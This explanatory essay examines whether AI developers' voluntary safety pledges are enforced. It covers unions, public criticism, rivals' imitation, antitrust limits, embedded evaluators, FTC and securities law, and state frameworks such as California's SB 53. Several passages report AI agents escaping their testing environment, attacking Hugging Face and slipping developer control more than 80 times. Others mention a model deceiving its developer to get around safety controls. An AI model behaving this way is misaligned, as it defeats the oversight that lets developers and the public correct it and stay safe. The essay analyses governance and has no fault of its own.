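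Even where the law protects employees, it may do so slowly. The workers whom Google fired over Project Nimbus complained to the National Labor Relations Board in April 2024, and HR NEWS found no publicly reported outcome more than two years later. Alexander expects the scarcity of top researchers to matter more than the law, because a company would hesitate to fire dozens of them at once even if it legally could. Scarcity gives less protection to a junior engineer or to a group of only three employees.

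A union could help most by watching for breaches from inside. If it made sure that every breach was noticed and punished, *p* and *r* in the rough sum for deterrence would rise from one half to 1, and a punishment just over twice the gain, instead of eight times, would be enough. Alexander suggests that a union could hold companies to their promises of September 2026, for example by demanding that they give outside evaluators access by a set date. He adds that executives who mean to keep their word should welcome this, because outsiders would have more reason to believe them.

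Alexander also thinks unions could help companies that want to slow down but fear their rivals. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a less transparent model before Anthropic did, OpenAI's union could ask Anthropic's whether its members would also strike over such a model. If both unions refused to work on one, neither company would have to worry about the other building it. Competition law is less strict about agreements between unions than about those between companies, although he accepts that this example might be borderline. Developers without such unions, like Meta or DeepSeek, could still build such a model.

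There are reasons to doubt that unions will soon hold AI companies to their safety pledges. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that white-collar workers in Silicon Valley have mostly stayed out of unions, though AI and immigration enforcement are giving some of them new reasons to join. A union's members would also own shares in the company and disagree about how dangerous its models are. If most of them wanted a faster launch, the union could pressure the cautious minority.

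The researchers' leverage may also be temporary. Alexander urges them to act quickly because AI could start to make them obsolete as early as next year. A company that expects this could accept a union's terms now and drop them once it needed fewer researchers.

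## Do rivals, critics and the public make developers keep their word?

Outside critics can influence an AI company's employees, who can resign or refuse to build its next model. Wiblin thinks criticism works because executives fear losing staff and many people inside the companies want to do the right thing anyway. He calls the record of such criticism "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. Critics can also respond within days, while a legislature may take years.

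Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says he has sometimes seen customers and the media produce the same effect.

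Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, since it justifies building the technology he warns about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite the practice, giving rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

The fear of losing recruits can only motivate a developer to keep a promise if keeping it costs less than losing them. Suppose a developer offers jobs to 200 researchers a year, and each one who accepts is worth $5 million more to it than the next-best candidate. If criticism cuts the acceptance rate from 60% to 55%, the developer loses ten researchers, or $50 million. Avoiding that loss is a good reason to publish a safety report on time, but not to give up a launch worth $1 billion.

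Wiblin's own recent example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a federal court in Washington accepted it. The order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin could see why Anthropic would not want to give federal officials wide discretion after its fights with the Trump administration, but he thought the draft would leave the company mostly free to decide when to stop.

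After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on states. Wiblin thought the changes it described were too small, because states still could not halt a model's training. Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further than those changes. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to exceed them "in most areas". This supports the claim that Anthropic made concessions, though the areas left out could still include the power to stop training.

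Critics succeeded more clearly with OpenAI's exit agreements, which the company withdrew in the same month that Vox exposed them. In both cases the company could give in without delaying a model. Neither case involved a broken safety pledge, so they show that criticism can change a company's policy but not that it can enforce a pledge.

### Google's late safety report

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is a more direct test. On 25 March, Google released the model, its most capable at the time, to the public without a model card. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google called the release experimental, but within days it had opened the model to free users of its chatbot. It published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and added more about outside testing at the end of the month.

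In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which Time reported. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to say which governments and outside groups had tested each model and when.

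Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute. But it told Time that it gave the institute the model only after the public release. A Google product director had earlier said the report was missing because the release was experimental.

The two sides mostly agreed about what Google had done but disagreed about whether it was a breach. The Seoul text set a deadline for safety frameworks but none for reports on individual models. It asked companies to be open about how they carried out their commitments and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing risks. A report published three weeks late arguably satisfies that wording, even though users went without the information in the meantime. In the rough calculation of deterrence, *p* was close to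 1 because everyone could see the delay, but the loose wording kept *q* low.

Google did not admit to breaking a promise. When it released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November, it published a model card and a report under its safety framework at about the same time. Embarrassment may have contributed, but in September California had passed a law that would require large developers, from January 2026, to publish a report when they released a new frontier model. Google would soon have had to publish on time anyway, so its better timing is weak evidence that the politicians changed its behaviour.

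### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Outsiders can also reward a company for keeping a promise. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. When the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, Amodei refused in late February 2026. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had used against foreign suppliers.

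Within hours, Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, announced an agreement to supply models for classified systems. Altman had just said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI said its contract included them. Critics replied that the contract seemed to allow anything the law allowed. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. Public pressure therefore improved the agreement's wording but did not stop OpenAI from replacing Anthropic while the government was punishing Anthropic for its limits.

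Rivals' employees were more supportive than their employers. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to hold the same limits, and more than 30, including Google's chief scientist, backed Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal. Some customers responded by cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

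This support probably did not make up for what the refusal could cost Anthropic. A free download earns a company little, while Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Most of the support also came after Amodei had refused, so it could have influenced his decision only if he expected it.

Courts gave Anthropic partial protection. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Both decisions were preliminary and concerned what the government may do to a company that refuses its demands. Neither required Anthropic or anyone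 else to honour limits on military use.

The dispute peaked in the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, so Anthropic kept one expensive promise and abandoned another within days. How much it cared about keeping its word can't by itself explain both decisions. The military limits were specific, and signing the Pentagon's terms would have been an obvious surrender that every employee could read about. Refusing also left Anthropic free to keep training more powerful models, whereas a pause would have taken it out of the competition to build them. Many people at rival companies agreed with the military limits, while even AI safety researchers disagreed about whether a pause by one company would do any good.

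### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic made a new promise that its rivals could match. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He wrote that every frontier developer, not just OpenAI, should act as if the incident had happened to it.

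Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access and check whether it followed its own safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone. Agreements among companies in democratic countries would come later, followed by agreements between governments. Amodei did not propose to stop training models.

His competitors Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the idea may not have been new to Altman, who said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

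Others suspected a commercial motive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. It agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. This didn't break either company's promise, because neither had promised to stop releasing models, but it does show that their shared language of pacing had so far done little to change how they competed for customers.

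The evaluators' access turned out to be narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, and in October it announced three tiers:

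| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove some details |
| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees were in the third tier. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, was only in the first tier. Mowshowitz still calls the original commitment excellent, but concludes that the companies have not fully kept it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

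These evaluators could make later promises easier to enforce. If an engineer's manager cuts a test short, METR's staff may notice before the release, which raises *p*. People would also take seriously the staff's view of whether the company broke its policy, which raises *q*. But the evaluators cannot impose a penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which creates the same conflict of interest as with the Accord's auditors.

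### The delay of 30 November

Companies give up some privacy to evaluators, but they also lose time if they delay a model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

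Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of another while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. It planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei wanted the law to begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, so Anthropic's voluntary wait was less than a quarter as long.

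The delay could weaken Anthropic's position against its rivals, since Amodei says only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would use up about half of its lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that it continued smaller research projects, which would make up for some of the lost time. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that its shares rose 8% when it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution.

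A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI's abilities should exceed people's. They said that OpenAI's pause in September had put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors, and that the company did not know what other laboratories were doing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise directly in September, but this time it responded to Anthropic's delay with proposals and a reminder of its earlier pause.

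OpenAI also made a costly decision when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, one of its policy executives, told British MPs that the model had not refused enough requests and that its alignment had not progressed enough. He presented the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A company that cites its restraint to politicians expects some credit for it, and that credit may be part of the reason for the decision. But releasing a model that fails its safety tests could also expose the company to lawsuits and angry customers.

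### Enforcement, imitation or fear?

None of this is enforcement in the strict sense, because the companies were making new pledges rather than keeping old ones under threat. Anthropic had already dropped its pause pledge, so none of its own promises required the November delay, and nobody had penalized it for breaking one. OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators before anyone could have punished it for refusing. The companies may still have feared disapproval.

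Imitation best explains the promise about evaluators. OpenAI could match it by writing one sentence, and refusing would have made it easy for recruits and journalists to compare the two companies. Imitation explains the delay less well, because if rivals felt strong pressure to copy whatever the most cautious company did, we would expect some of them to postpone their own next models.

The year's incidents probably mattered more. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for his September plan, and Altman's account of weeks of discussion at OpenAI fits that timing. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay in November. A general fear left over from the summer could still have contributed, since he had urged companies to act on the attack as if it were their own.

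The companies were also preparing for regulation. Three days after Altman promised to admit evaluators, Politico reported that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make admitting them compulsory. Amodei presented Anthropic's steps in November as demonstrating the principles he wanted in law. A company that expects a rule benefits from adopting it early, because it can influence the details and its rivals will later face the same burden. This motive would have been stronger if regulation had looked certain, but in September Trump had rejected the call for a slowdown.

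These explanations lead to different predictions about January. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security. He is the judge of that, and outsiders can't easily see when a company starts training a model. If evaluators said the work was unfinished and Anthropic went ahead, the reaction of its staff and rivals would show whether the summer's alarm had turned into a norm. If training starts on time and nobody outside knows whether the safeguards are ready, the episode will reveal very little about enforcement.

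### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

OpenAI complains that it does not know what other laboratories are doing. An obvious solution is for the companies to agree on a pace and check one another. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes such a scheme. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They all study the danger, put precautions in place and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

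In one version of the scheme, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In others, the developers sign an agreement, share an auditor or follow a legal requirement. The voluntary version is weak for the reasons that made Anthropic give up its pledge. The signed agreement would be stronger but could be illegal, because competitors would be agreeing not to make something customers want to buy.

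American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal, whatever good they might do. O'Keefe (2021) explains in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that these usually include boycotts and joint refusals to produce a product. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm, and can still find them illegal.

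A good safety argument is not enough to get an exemption from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument, saying that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". O'Keefe notes that the society's argument closely resembles the case against racing in AI, which holds that competition makes companies spend too little on safety.

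O'Keefe suggests a narrower option, in which a professional body for AI engineers might forbid its members to build unsafe systems. In 1999, the court gave fuller consideration to a dental association's limits on advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's services. By analogy, O'Keefe thinks a court might use the rule of reason if the ban on unsafe systems came from a professional body, did not directly affect prices or output, and corrected a market failure. Here the failure would be that engineers know far more than their clients about whether a system is safe.

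This argument works only if the benefits go to customers, so the engineers could not defend their ban by pointing to the danger to everyone else. But danger to the public is the main reason for wanting a pause pledge. For example, a biological weapon built with an AI model would mostly kill people who were not the developer's customers.

O'Keefe also discusses a case about peer sanctions, in which the American Medical Association had told doctors not to associate professionally with people who practised unscientific medicine, including chiropractors. In 1983, an appeals court held that the rule deserved a fuller hearing because the association said it was protecting patients. The association got that hearing but eventually lost. O'Keefe claims only that his route is arguable, not that a court would approve it. Engineering codes offer some encouragement. The National Society of Professional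 Engineers' ethics board decided that an engineer could not write software that understated a power generator's pollution, and O'Keefe knew of no antitrust suit against such safety rules.

Antitrust law helps explain the form of the September pledges. A company can generally decide on its own to copy what a rival has announced, because the main American ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. Amodei could therefore commit Anthropic alone and invite governments to require the same of others, and Altman could publicly match him. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The conditional promises that AI Lab Watch recommends are riskier, because "we will delay if you do" can look like an offer to collude.

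This form leaves rivals with few ways to enforce a pledge. If OpenAI quietly narrows its evaluators' access, Anthropic can criticise OpenAI or narrow its own evaluators' access in return, but it has no agreement to invoke. It also can't safely organise other companies to stop dealing with OpenAI, the kind of exclusion that made the diamond dealers' club powerful.

### A standards body

An independent body could set common rules without the companies having to negotiate a slowdown. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks had begun before that month's calls for pacing.

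Such a body would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a pact between rivals. In a 1988 case, the Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgment and set through a process that members with a financial interest can't bias. That would favour a body run by independent scientists over one run by the developers' executives.

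Musk wanted rivals, including three or four leading Chinese companies, to test each other's models before release. A competitor has the skill and motive to find faults, but it could also exaggerate them to delay a launch. Independent testers would have less reason to exaggerate, though they would still need enough access to understand the models.

The comparison with FINRA is misleading in one important respect, because American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA. A government agency oversees FINRA's rules, and FINRA can bar a broker from the industry. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body after a bad result and release the model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change what companies do without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix those problems.

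The body could gain some power from buyers. If a hospital or a bank chose to buy only models it had certified, a developer that left the body would lose sales without rivals having to organise a boycott. But buyers would have to care more about the certificate than about getting the most capable model, and pressure from buyers would do little to restrain a company that used a dangerous model only for its own research.

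## When does law make a voluntary pledge binding?

A developer that leaves a voluntary standards body is still subject to the law. A voluntary promise can later gain legal force if the company uses it to win customers or sell shares, or if a statute requires the company to follow its own safety framework.

### Promises to customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The statement or omission also has to be material, meaning likely to affect what customers bought or did. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

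A developer that advertises outside testing of every model and then skips the tests has probably made a misleading statement. It is harder to tell whether the statement was material to buyers, because a firm that buys a coding assistant may not care whether anyone tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons. The FTC normally presumes that explicit advertising claims are material, but that presumption is less useful if the developer made the promise only to governments, in a summit document that few customers have read.

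The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, is a good model because that company also rewrote its promise. Gateway's privacy policy said that it would not sell or rent customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003, it began renting the information to marketers without consent. It then changed the policy to allow this and kept renting information collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy to information already collected was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

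The Gateway case closely resembles Habryka's analogy of the rewritten privacy policy, but it would be a weak precedent for a case against Anthropic over dropping its pause pledge. Gateway's customers could not take back the information they had handed over, whereas Anthropic announced its change and subscribers who disliked it could cancel. The people who relied most on the pledge were probably researchers who took jobs at the company, and consumer law is poorly suited to their complaint.

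Gateway paid so little partly because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. It paid no fine then, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. An AI developer might similarly face little more than years of supervision for its first broken promise, but have to pay much more for the next one.

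The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, a day after six of them signed the voluntary Accord. The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October, the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

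The request for marketing materials would make sense in a deception case, where the FTC has to compare what a company told customers with what it did. But when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on the inquiry, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Outsiders can complain to the FTC but can't make it act. The privacy group EPIC's complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices almost two years before the agency confirmed its investigation.

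States have similar laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

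Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from any misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims at that point. Each defendant's total fine would depend on how the court counted violations. It would be $200,000 if the court counted eighty incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians.

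Private citizens have a harder time suing over a promise made to the public. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking for a pause in the state until OpenAI restores its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research. One claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community and doesn't require anyone to have relied on the promise.

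### Promises to investors

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them if they lost money as a result. The claim is easiest to prove for shares sold in a public offering, because the company can be liable for a material false statement in its filing even if it made an honest mistake. Investors who sue over other statements generally must prove that executives knew a statement was false or were reckless about it. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore increased the legal risk of describing its safety work inaccurately.

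Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each after saying in its filing that outsiders test every model before release. A newspaper then reveals that the developer skipped the tests, and the price falls to $90. The buyers have lost $1 billion. If the revelation caused the whole fall, the company could owe them far more than a regulator would fine it.

Courts are less receptive to claims about broad statements of values. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking it. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because it considered such codes inherently aspirational. Specific assurances are riskier for a company. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing said the model was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown, although an internal review had found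 a safety problem with the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the securities regulator's charges, without admitting or denying them.

Investors also have different interests from the public. They have no loss to claim if nobody discovers that a company skipped a test, and they may lose money if the company keeps an expensive promise. A company can satisfy securities law by admitting that its safeguards are weak. Anthropic ruled out slowing down alone in its filing, so investors would struggle to argue that they had expected it to pause.

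### Statutes that require a framework

Legislators have started to turn companies' own policies into law, which broadly fits Wildeford's path from pledge to law. Williams and Freund say that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Before they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety assessments. They must also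 follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't.

New York's law has a similar design. In the EU, companies can show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models by signing a code of practice, which commits them to writing and following a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

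| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Under the code, signatories whose models pose systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
| Who sees it | The public, with some redactions | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
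| Is breaking one's own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Not automatically, but it can be evidence of breaking the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for certain safety staff | General state employment law | The EU's general whistleblower rules |

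Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Wiblin groups it with California's and New York's, and suggests that these laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation in February and noted that SB 53 had made such commitments legally binding, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

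When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, possibly because SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack badly. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but the attack apparently injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but the state would have to prove the deception. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

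### If a developer skips a test

Suppose again that a developer's framework promises an outside laboratory two months to test whether its model helps users with biological weapons, but the developer releases the model after two weeks.

California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the breach of the framework, and another penalty if the developer's report on the model falsely implied that the tests were complete. New York could impose similar penalties for conduct after its law takes effect. In Illinois, the outcome would depend on what SB 315 requires of the developer's testing. The FTC would have a case mainly if the developer had advertised the tests. Investors would have one if the company had misled them and its share price fell when the truth came out.

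In the EU, the Commission would ask whether the developer had adequately assessed and reduced the model's risks, as the AI Act requires. If the developer had signed the code, failing to follow its own framework would count against it. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, and could also restrict or withdraw the model.

If launching early is worth $1 billion to the developer, a single Californian penalty of $1 million would cost it a thousandth of its gain, even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum fine is large enough to deter the developer, but only if it is likely to be imposed. If the Commission has a 50% chance of finding out, a 50% chance of then concluding that the developer broke the law, and a 50% chance of then imposing the maximum, the expected fine is less than €190 million.

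A cautious chief executive might also amend the framework before the launch. SB 53 lets a developer make a major change and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. On the morning of the launch, the developer could therefore cut the promised testing period to two weeks and argue that it had followed the framework in force. Such a cut would be harder under the EU's code, which sets minimum standards for evaluating models and normally expects developers to use independent outside evaluators.

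### The incentive to promise less

When a government can punish a company for breaking its framework, every precise promise becomes a legal risk. Suppose a framework contains 50 precise promises, and the company has an independent 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one during the year. The company has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. If its lawyers cut the list to ten promises, the chance falls to 18%, although its practices may be no safer.

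Lawyers can also replace a precise promise with a vague one. A company that promises "appropriate testing before release" is much harder to catch breaking its word than one that promises two months of testing with a named laboratory. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but leaves much of the substance to the company, so it may reward vague drafting. In the rough calculation of deterrence, the statute raises the penalty *S*, but the company can respond with vaguer wording, which lowers *q*, the chance that people agree it broke its promise.

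Anthropic's response to the law partly fits this prediction. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond those duties. Two months later, it dropped the pause pledge from that policy. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, breaking the pause pledge would not have violated the law's duty to follow it.

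But the law probably did not cause Anthropic to drop the pledge. Karnofsky had other reasons for wanting version 3.0, and he began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. Keeping two documents might even encourage ambitious promises, because a company can set a difficult goal in the voluntary one without risking a fine if it misses it.

It is also unclear whether separating the documents keeps the voluntary one from becoming binding. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description, so the state could argue that Anthropic has to follow both documents. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. A better test of the incentive would be to compare successive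 versions of each company's compliance framework and count how many specific tests and deadlines disappear.

### How publication helps peers

The best reply to this objection is that mandatory publication makes breaches easier for peers to see, even if the official penalty is small. Google could defend its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the Seoul commitments set no deadline. California law now requires the report before deployment, so a journalist or a rival's employee can spot a missing one on launch day. They can also compare the tests in a published report with those the company promised in its framework.

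Legal investigations can give peers information that companies would not volunteer. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Researchers can consider that number when choosing an employer, and customers can ask about it before signing a contract. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office also said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about these incidents.

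Companies can also remove trade secrets from the frameworks they publish, and they give the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Peers therefore learn least about the models that companies keep for themselves. If a company publishes only vague promises, its peers have little to compare its conduct with. The EU's minimum standards limit this vagueness, but much of the evidence goes to regulators rather than the public.

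Employees may have to disclose what the documents leave out. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers or violations, and companies must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. If an employee proves that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must show it had legitimate, independent reasons. Courts can also award her lawyers' fees, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

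These protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report to authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. They probably would not protect a researcher who discussed a concern with a friend at an outside evaluator, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

California also has a general whistleblower law that protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Under SB 53, a company's failure to follow its own framework can now be such a violation. An engineer outside the safety team who saw her company skip a promised test could therefore report it to the state with legal protection. Before 2026 she might not have been protected, because skipping the test might not have broken any law.

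### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress could displace much of this state system. The draft bill that Wiblin criticised became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published details and Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

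Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek an order blocking the model, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

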